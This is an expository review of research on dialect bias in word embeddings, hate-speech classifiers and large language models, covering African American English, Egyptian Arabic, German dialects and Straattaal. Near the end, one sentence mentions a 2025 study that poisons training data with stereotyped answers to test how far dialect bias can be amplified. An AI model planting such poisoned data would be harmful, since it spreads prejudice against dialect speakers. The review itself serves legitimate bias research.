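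No correlation between WEAT and unfairness held across all conditions. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec vectors, but not significant with fastText vectors. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. The correlation for recall there was moderately positive when the bias was changed with Attract-Repel and moderately negative when it was changed by editing the corpora. For Spanish, there was no positive correlation for gender bias under any condition, and only one for bias against migrants, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think is probably noise.

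With unmodified English fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower. Changing the algorithm thus moved the gap by 14 points and reversed its direction, so standard and dialect vectors, and the systems that use them, are comparable only if the vectors were trained with the same algorithm.

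Katô and Miyao suspected that many of these correlations were weak because WEAT and the systems involved different words. The standard WEAT lists cover careers, school subjects and the arts, while the pronoun test uses jobs such as *physician* and *secretary*. Moving *algebra* away from *he* does nothing to *secretary*. They therefore took their word lists from the test data itself, made 45 versions of the vectors with different amounts of bias and calculated the correlations again, for both word2vec and fastText:

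| Unfairness in the system | Words used for WEAT | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, men and women | Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Pronouns, men and women | Jobs from the pronoun test | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, aimed at men and women | Words from the labelled tweets | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, African American and white English | Words from the labelled tweets | −0.23 to 0.24 |

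WEAT predicts the behaviour of the pronoun system very well when the words match. Katô and Miyao deliberately moved these words, so the result is also good evidence that the vectors influence the system. But vectors with a WEAT score of zero still left a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, so a system can be unfair even when the score is zero.

Matching the words barely helped with hate speech. None of the correlations for African American English was significant, though with 45 versions a true correlation of 0.3 could easily go undetected. Katô and Miyao suggest that the difference lies in the tasks. A pronoun system links one word to another, which is close to what WEAT measures, while a hate-speech detector classifies a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Contextual models also need matching data. In *Choose Your Lenses*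 (2022), a strong correlation between the bias inside a model and the bias of its decisions disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets.

The German result is therefore compatible with the missing correlations. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues measured a bias in the vectors, then tested for a closely related one in a classifier whose only input is a single word's vector. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues mostly measured one association and tested for a different one, in systems that are also trained on thousands of labelled texts. Suppose the first number in a vector reflects gender and the second reflects pleasantness. Two names with the vectors (0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.1) would score the same on a gender test, but 0.4 apart on a sentiment classifier that uses only the second number.

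For the same reason, the higher Egyptian score for mathematics in *AraWEAT* is very weak evidence about an Egyptian hate-speech filter, even if the score is not due to chance. It would matter more for a program that compares those words directly, such as one that recommends university courses whose titles are similar to a student's self-description.

### Dialect mistaken for abuse

A program can also be unfair to dialect speakers by making errors on their writing, whatever stereotypes its vectors contain. The best-documented case is hate-speech detection on African American English, where two studies from 2019 found large differences. To identify the dialect, both used the statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets and census data.

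Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one with about 25,000 tweets and one with about 100,000. These are the error rates on test tweets:

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: not offensive, but classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
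| Smaller collection: offensive or hateful, but classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: not abusive, but classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: abusive, hateful or spam, but classified as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too strict with African American English and too lenient with white-aligned English. Overall accuracy hides this, and in the smaller collection it was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). These figures imply that crowd workers labelled at least 87% of the African American English test tweets as offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly every tweet in the dialect would seem very accurate. They also imply that the 46.3% is based on a small share of the dialect tweets.

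Larger samples gave smaller but still substantial gaps. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave Blodgett and colleagues' tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues also tested 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, and the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. This comparison doesn't depend on a program's guess about dialect. Many African Americans don't tweet in the dialect, which would narrow the gap.

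These classifiers started from GloVe vectors, so the vectors could have contributed. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, avoided ready-made vectors for exactly this reason. Their classifiers simply give a weight to each word and short phrase in a tweet. They trained on five labelled collections and compared how often each classifier flagged tweets by users who write mostly in African American or mostly in white-aligned English:

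| Training tweets and who labelled them | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with 17 chosen terms, researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Tweets from the same source, activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Tweets with terms from a hate-speech list, US crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| As above | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Tweets with ten chosen terms, researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
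| Random tweets plus some with listed terms, crowd workers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| As above | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

This gap appears consistently without any embeddings, so biased vectors aren't necessary for it. Replacing the vectors in a hate-speech filter may therefore leave most of the problem. Neither study measured how much the vectors add to the gap, although Sap and colleagues report that their findings held with other classifiers in preliminary experiments.

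These percentages show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Some words that the classifiers treat as insults are more common in African American English tweets. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets containing a reclaimed racial term, most gaps shrank, and two of the hate speech gaps reversed slightly. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on a partly random sample of tweets labeled 7.4% of the African American English tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

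### How the labels become skewed

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about a tweet's dialect or author changes how people label it, using 1,351 tweets. Without any such information, crowd workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers who stated their race were white. Some workers may have judged more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the drop doesn't prove that they understood the tweets better.

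Annotators' labels also vary with their prejudices. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that novice annotators' labels are associated with their stereotypes about the groups mentioned. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

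The choice of tweets can skew a collection before anyone labels it. Searching for words from a list of insults collects a disproportionate amount of African American English, because some of those words are common in friendly conversation among its speakers. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) found that certain topics in the largest collection were associated with the dialect and disproportionately labelled abusive. In that collection, 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela, and its creators didn't report whether this had affected how the annotators read American slang.

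The problem in the 2019 classifiers persists in at least some newer tools. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used contextual model, and found that it rated African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. For "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8. A ratio can be large even when both scores are tiny, so the effect on users depends on the score at which a platform removes posts. Suppose harmless standard posts score around 0.20 and harmless dialect posts around 0.36. A platform with a threshold of 0.9 would keep nearly all of them, while one with a threshold of 0.3 would remove a typical dialect post and keep a typical standard one. Ghimire regards the seemingly neutral choice of threshold as the more worrying harm.

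These results all concern American English. Arabic filters could make similar mistakes if their annotators come from a different country than the writers. A Moroccan annotator might take an Egyptian joke for an insult, but the American percentages can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Which vectors to use

Using only standard vectors takes the least work, and the standard corpus is usually large enough to give stable vectors. But the system handles dialect badly. Suppose a filter averages the vectors of the words in an eight-word post that contains one mild swear word. If three of the other words are dialect words without vectors, they are left out of the average, so the swear word's share rises from one eighth to one fifth and the filter overestimates how rude the post is. Standard vectors make sense for a program that handles only formal text, or when a test on dialect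 posts has shown that they work.

Mixed vectors, trained on both varieties together, cover the dialect words and suit people who switch between varieties in one sentence. Words that exist only in the dialect also benefit, because the standard text improves the vectors of neighbouring words. Mixed vectors are weaker for words that the varieties share but use differently. If a word occurs 20,000 times in the standard text and 1,000 times in the dialect text, fewer than 5% of its training examples show the dialect meaning, so its vector mostly reflects the standard meaning. A developer can repeat the dialect text several times during training to raise its share, but this also repeats the peculiarities of a small corpus.

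Training separate vectors for each variety keeps such meanings apart. Another experiment by Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues comes closest to testing this approach. They trained classifiers to recognise sexist comments on the Facebook pages of German parties, starting from random vectors or from vectors trained on Wikipedia, political social media or sexist comments. The more closely the bias in the vectors resembled the bias in the comments, the better the classifier worked. The best version reached 92% accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%, though only on comments whose words all had vectors. The texts differed in subject and tone, not in dialect, so the experiment supports using vectors from similar text more than splitting by variety.

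Using separate vectors for each variety has practical drawbacks. The program must first identify the variety, and identification tools make more mistakes on short and unusually spelled posts. A classifier trained on one set of vectors also won't work with the other, because the tenth number in a vector from one set is unrelated to the tenth number in a vector from the other. The developer must either label examples in both varieties or align the sets with a linear transformation, as Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues did to compare Wikipedia with social media. Alignment works best if most shared words mean the same in both varieties, but the words that justify separate vectors are the least likely to do so.

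As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested whether mixed or separate vectors lead a system to treat dialect speakers more fairly. Mixed vectors are probably the safer starting point when there is little dialect text. Separate vectors become more attractive when the dialect corpus is large and users rarely mix dialect with the standard language.

### Removing bias from the vectors

Removing a gender direction from the vectors is quick and needs no new text, but most of the gender information remains. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that existing methods mostly hide the bias and shouldn't be trusted to make a model gender-neutral.

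Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of reducing bias in their sentiment classifier. Adjusting the vectors of neutral words reduced it somewhat, but adjusting the classifier's learned decision boundary reduced it much more. They explain that the classifier learns further associations that correcting the vectors doesn't address.

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that predicts people's occupations from text. Traditional debiasing of the word vectors, a technique Bolukbasi had helped to invent, could make the classifier more biased, because the debiased vectors passed it information about gender with less noise. A fairly small change to the method avoided the problem.

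Dialect also makes it harder to find suitable word lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues decided which Spanish vectors to move by expanding their lists with each word's nearest neighbours in a ready-made model. The neighbours were mostly formal words from news and scientific articles, poorly suited to tweets, and no model with more casual language was readily available. An Egyptian developer who used Standard Arabic lists would have the same problem. The method would correct words near *rajul* and *imra'a* but could miss those that Egyptians associate with *ragil* and *sitt*.

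Some tools also need the information that debiasing removes. The German classifier detected sexism best when its word vectors contained similar sexism, so removing that sexism could make a moderation filter worse at protecting women. Removing a gender direction also doesn't stop a filter from deleting harmless posts written in dialect.

### Testing the finished system

Testing the system itself shows whether it treats dialect speakers worse, whatever the cause. To test a comment filter, the developer would collect harmless and abusive comments in each variety, then compare how often the filter deletes harmless comments and how often it misses abusive ones. The filter can harm dialect speakers by deleting more of their harmless comments or by protecting them less from abuse, and a single accuracy figure can hide either problem.

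People who speak the dialect should label the comments. If outsiders mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, a filter that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Sap and colleagues counted false alarms only among tweets that crowd workers had judged inoffensive, so the true share of harmless dialect tweets that the classifiers flagged may be higher.

A few hundred comments from each variety can be enough for the test. Suppose a filter deletes 10% of harmless dialect comments and 5% of harmless standard ones. With 400 comments from each variety, the difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. With 100 from each, the interval includes zero. Training new vectors takes far more text than this, but paying several speakers to judge each comment still costs money.

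After a test reveals a gap, the developer can change one part at a time. If dialect vectors reduce the false alarms while the labels stay the same, the old vectors contributed to them. If they don't, the developer can next try new labels from dialect speakers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that testing applications directly may take no more work than searching for a combination of word lists, algorithm and task in which WEAT predicts unfairness. They see the main obstacle as a shortage of test data marked with the group each text comes from or concerns.

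## What carries over to large language models

Developers train a large language model on text in many language varieties, so Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic share one set of parameters, and no word has one fixed vector. Researchers therefore can't compare two sets of vectors the way they do with static embeddings. Instead, they can keep the model fixed and change the dialect of the input, or change the share of dialect text in the training data. Changing the input takes far less computation, and most published results come from that method.

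A single model can still respond differently to different varieties. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine open models the same reasoning problems in African American English and standard American English. A simple classifier could identify the variety of a problem from the model's internal state at the moment of answering, with at least 99% accuracy. A model could therefore link nursing with women more strongly in one variety than in the other.

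### Insults in Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic

*Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) comes closest to repeating the Arabic comparison with contextual models. It tests 23 models in English, German, Modern Standard Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, measuring how strongly they associate insults with 270 marginalised groups, such as Nubians in Egypt, refugees and people with disabilities, and with 60 dominant groups.

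Their main test is for masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words around it. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a word is insulting or harmless, such as two versions of "You are a ___ Nubian man". The model predicts each of the other words in turn, and the sentence's score is

Σ log P(u | the rest of the sentence)

where u runs over the words that both versions share. The final result is the share of pairs in which the insulting version scores higher. Elsafoury and Hartmann describe 0 as low bias and 1 as high bias, but at 0.5 the model favours neither version overall, and below 0.5 it more often favours the harmless one.

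| Model | Egyptian | Modern Standard Arabic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBART | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| AraALBERT | 0.560 | 0.424 | 0.136 |
| AraBERT | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.035 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (multilingual) | 0.595 | 0.560 | 0.035 |
| CAMeLBERT-DA (trained on dialect) | 0.576 | 0.341 | 0.235 |

All five models score higher in Egyptian. Elsafoury and Hartmann added CAMeLBERT-DA to see whether a model trained on dialect text would also score higher in Egyptian, and it has the largest difference.

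The test sentences are in Egyptian Arabic, but they insult religious, ethnic and other groups by name rather than speakers of the dialect. The scores therefore don't measure prejudice against those speakers, although Elsafoury and Hartmann write of bias "against" the dialect and compare their result with findings on African American English. The test also doesn't cover mathematics, science or careers, so it can't confirm or contradict the results from static Arabic embeddings.

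The two sets of sentences also seem to name partly different groups. Elsafoury and Hartmann combined the sentence templates in each language with the groups of the corresponding countries, and included refugees only for Egypt and Germany. Each set reuses the same 37 insulting and 37 harmless templates thousands of times, so a few awkward translations could shift the average.

The Egyptian scores may also be higher because people insult each other in dialect. "You are a" followed by an insult is common in online arguments in Egyptian but unusual in Modern Standard Arabic, which few people quarrel in. A model that had learned this would assign the insulting sentences a higher probability in Egyptian, whatever group they named. Two results fit this explanation. For religion and ethnicity, the Arabic models gave high scores to dominant groups as well as marginalised ones, and the difference between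 Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic is largest in the model trained on dialect. Testing sentences that name no group, such as "You are a ___ man", would show how much of that difference remains.

In another experiment, seven generative models completed sentences about the groups in both varieties, and Elsafoury and Hartmann counted the completions that contained a word from a list of hurtful words. The rate was higher in Egyptian than in Modern Standard Arabic for six of the seven models. It was 7.5% compared with 5.9% for the Arabic model Jais, and 0.53% compared with 0.2% for GPT-4. For Llama 3.1, the rate was lower in Egyptian (5% compared with 6.3%). The Arabic list has only 1,147 entries, includes some English words and lacks many Arabic insults, so differences this small could depend on which variety's insults it covers.

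### What the dialect model learned from

Elsafoury and Hartmann suggest that the models score higher in Egyptian because they were trained on too little of it. They argue that news text is in Modern Standard Arabic, while Wikipedia and web crawls are "usually in local dialects", mostly those of the Gulf states, where internet access is best. They describe CAMeLBERT-DA as trained on dialect text from Wikipedia and web crawls, and say its scores support this explanation.

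Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021), who developed CAMeLBERT, describe its training data differently in *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*. They list telephone transcripts, online comments, tweets, song lyrics and Egyptian text messages as sources for the dialect model. The Arabic Wikipedia and a large web crawl went into their Modern Standard Arabic model instead, which fits with Egyptian Arabic having its own edition of Wikipedia. Even Arabic tweets are often not in dialect. A dialect identifier that Inoue and colleagues ran on three collections of tweets classified between 57% and 78% of the sentences as Modern Standard Arabic.

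The claim about Wikipedia and web text is therefore probably wrong. CAMeLBERT-DA's scores are still valid, but they come from a model trained largely on conversation and social media. They also make it less likely that a general lack of dialect text causes the higher Egyptian scores, since this model was trained on 5.8 billion words of dialect. A lack of Egyptian text in particular could still be the cause, because Inoue and colleagues don't report how many of those words come from each country.

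### What models associate with dialect speakers

Research on what models associate with dialect speakers mostly uses the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics. In the original test, people hear the same content in two accents and rate the speakers, so any difference in the ratings must come from the accent.

Valentin Hofmann and three co-authors adapted this test to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They inserted a tweet in African American English, or its translation into standard American English, into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities of possible next words. For a trait x, the association with the dialect is

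mean of log(p(x | dialect text) / p(x | standard text))

If *lazy* is twice as likely after the dialect version of every tweet, its association score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 2,019 translated tweets and on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. The five adjectives that GPT-2 and RoBERTa associated most strongly with the dialect were *dirty*, *stupid*, *rude*, *ignorant* and *lazy*. For GPT-4 they were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. But when the prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly, GPT-4's top five included *intelligent* and *brilliant*.

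In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the African American English writers and 62.1% of the standard English writers. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. The models also associated the dialect with less prestigious jobs, but the strength of a job's association with the dialect explains only 19% of the variation in job prestige.

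Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, made the adjectives the models produced more favourable only when African Americans were mentioned by name. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of these adjectives rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For the dialect texts, the average stayed about the same (−1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5).

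Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Aya. They took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, and had GPT-4o translate them into standard German. A native speaker corrected the translations. Each model then received a dialect text by "Writer A" and its standard version by "Writer B", or the reverse, and assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five of the adjectives fitted a stereotype about dialect speakers, such as *uneducated*, and five fitted its opposite. The score is

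(share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

If the dialect writer gets four *uneducated* words and one *educated* word, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for *uneducated*, the highest possible value. In a second task, the models made recommendations about the writers, such as which should apply to be a farmworker and which a psychiatrist. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education decisions, so more than 95% of them followed the stereotype. These scores measure how consistent a stereotype is rather than how strong, so a model that rates the dialect writer as only slightly less likely to be educated can still choose the same way every time.

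To check whether the models were just reacting to unusual spelling, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect texts with standard texts in which about half the words contained errors or had been swapped, added or deleted at random. Every model showed less bias against these texts than against real dialect for all the traits except friendliness. Larger models were also more biased than smaller ones from the same family, including in all 22 significant comparisons with dialect texts in the decision task.

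Bui and colleagues found that telling a model someone writes in a dialect usually produced even more bias than showing it text in that dialect. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's flattering adjectives for African Americans, but Hofmann and colleagues got those by naming a race, not a way of writing. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting races, and they have probably done much less about dialects.

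The study most similar to WEAT is about Straattaal ("street language"), a Dutch urban variety with many words from the languages of Surinamese, Moroccan and Antillean migrants. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, had seven models assign 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names. One name was typical of people with a migration background and the other was not. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores follow the stereotype, the results were:

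| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 |

Forty Dutch speakers who did a shorter version of the task scored 0.84, about the same as the two highest-scoring models. These scores don't necessarily mean that the models are prejudiced, because Straattaal developed among migrants and their neighbours.

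Oldenhof and colleagues also doubt the earlier assumption that the task measures "implicit" attitudes. People sorted every word according to the stereotype in 100 of the 160 tests they completed, which suggests that they noticed the two kinds of words and applied a rule. Bui and colleagues used the same kind of task, so some of their very high scores could also come from sorting by category.

The stereotypes differ from one variety to another. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the matched-guise method to a Nigerian variety of English, which the models associated with words such as *corrupt*, *foreign* and *dangerous*. The models associated African American English with different stereotypes, so they don't simply rate all nonstandard language lower.

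None of these experiments shows what dialect text teaches a model, because the researchers changed only the input. The prejudice may come from standard-language articles about dialect speakers, from parodies of them, or from text in the dialect itself. Hofmann and colleagues attribute it to stereotypes in web text, including mock African American English, but didn't trace those stereotypes to particular documents. The German results suggest that standard-language text contributes, since naming a dialect is enough to trigger the stereotype. A model trained only on newspapers could learn to associate Bavarian speakers with little education.

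### The case for training on more varieties

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that training data covering more varieties of a language would reduce stereotyping. They treat every training corpus as a sample of some variety. A corpus written mostly by educated white people from coastal cities is a poor sample of American English, and a model trained on it learns how that group sees everyone else. Other groups are portrayed negatively partly because "they are not allowed to portray themselves" in the data. Sampling deliberately from every major dialect would add these groups' own accounts of themselves.

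Grieve and colleagues concede that a model trained on a perfectly balanced corpus would still produce some racist text, because some English text is racist. They suggest giving extra weight to the language varieties of disadvantaged groups. They report no experiments, but other studies provide evidence on parts of their argument.

Dialects are underrepresented in training data. Deas and colleagues classified only 0.07% of the documents in C4 as African American English, so even ten times as much would be less than 1% of the corpus. But collecting more song lyrics and companies' imitations of the dialect from the web could strengthen the stereotypes, so the additional text would have to come from speakers writing as themselves.

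Speakers may also share some of the stereotypes about their variety. Oldenhof and colleagues gave people a version of the Implicit Association Test, and the 20 who used Straattaal linked it with a migration background about as strongly as the 42 who didn't (0.84 and 0.97, not a significant difference). The users rated it more favourably, by about 21 points on a 100-point scale. If their writing shows the same pattern, training a model on it might make the model's evaluation of Straattaal more favourable without weakening the association with migrants. However, these groups are small, and test answers aren't the same as everyday writing.

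The argument also applies only to stereotypes about the group whose texts are added. Egyptians writing in dialect may describe Egyptians more fairly than foreign news agencies do, but that is no reason to expect them to write differently about women and mathematics.

Grieve and colleagues expect the same remedy to improve poor performance on dialect, and the case for that is much stronger. When Inoue and colleagues compared Arabic models, whether the training text was in the same variety of Arabic as the task mattered more than the amount of text. But Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English text better than smaller ones and had stronger stereotypes about its speakers. This shows that better performance needn't bring less prejudice, though it doesn't refute Grieve and colleagues' argument, because the study varied the size of the models and not the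 training data.

### Changing the training mix

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) report the closest test of the argument so far. They started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained on a huge general corpus, and trained it further on pairs of answers in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful one. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 74,806 of these examples into African American English, then trained one version of the model on the original examples, one on the translations and one on an equal mix of both.

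They then repeated the matched-guise test with personality traits and jobs, using both translated pairs of tweets and unrelated tweets. The table shows how much the average association with African American English changed during the additional training:

| Share of African American English | Traits, translated pairs | Traits, unrelated tweets | Jobs, translated pairs | Jobs, unrelated tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
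| 0% | 0.175 | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.239 |
| 50% | 0.106 | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| 100% | 0.157 | 0.257 | 0.194 | 0.327 |

In three of the four columns, the change increases with the share of dialect. But these changes are averaged over flattering and insulting traits, so if *brilliant* and *lazy* both become more likely after dialect text, the average rises without any change in prejudice. Which traits the model associates with the dialect matters more, and Barnhart and colleagues found that this changed little. Both before and after training, the model associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English.

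This result is only weak evidence against Grieve and colleagues. Translation changes the wording of an example but not the opinions in it, so the added training data contained more dialect but no new accounts by people who speak it. GPT-3.5 also shows strong stereotypes about African American English, so its translations may be caricatures. Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of parameters added to a model that had already been trained far more extensively on ordinary text. Including dialect from the start of training could have a larger effect.

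Training aimed directly at the prejudice has had some success. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports that fine-tuning for equal treatment of the two dialects reduced the bias on five of 12 traits, including stupidity and incoherence. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes the opposite approach, mixing different shares of deliberately stereotyped answers to African American English prompts into ordinary training examples. It tests the effect of planted stereotypes rather than the effect of what dialect speakers write.

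Later stages of training could also weaken the effect of extra dialect text. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, to decide which answers to reinforce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored African American English texts lower than standard ones. Yang found a less consistent pattern. Isolated dialect words received higher scores, but the penalties for whole texts varied with the task and the model.

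It is also hard to predict whether stereotypes learned from dialect text would affect answers in the standard language. During training, each text shifts the model's parameters in some direction. Yang found that these directions differ more between African American English and standard English versions of the same problem than between two unrelated standard English texts. What a model learns from one variety may therefore carry over only partly to the other.

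As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains language models from scratch on different shares of dialect and then measures their stereotypes. Suitable models already exist for Arabic. Inoue and colleagues used the same settings to train one CAMeLBERT model on 5.8 billion words of dialect and another on 6.3 billion words of Modern Standard Arabic. They also trained one on a mixture that is about one third dialect by file size. They tested the models on tasks such as recognising names and sentiment, but not on stereotypes. Running the same gender tests on the dialect and standard models would be the nearest equivalent to comparing two sets of static vectors, although the models' training texts differ in medium as well as dialect.
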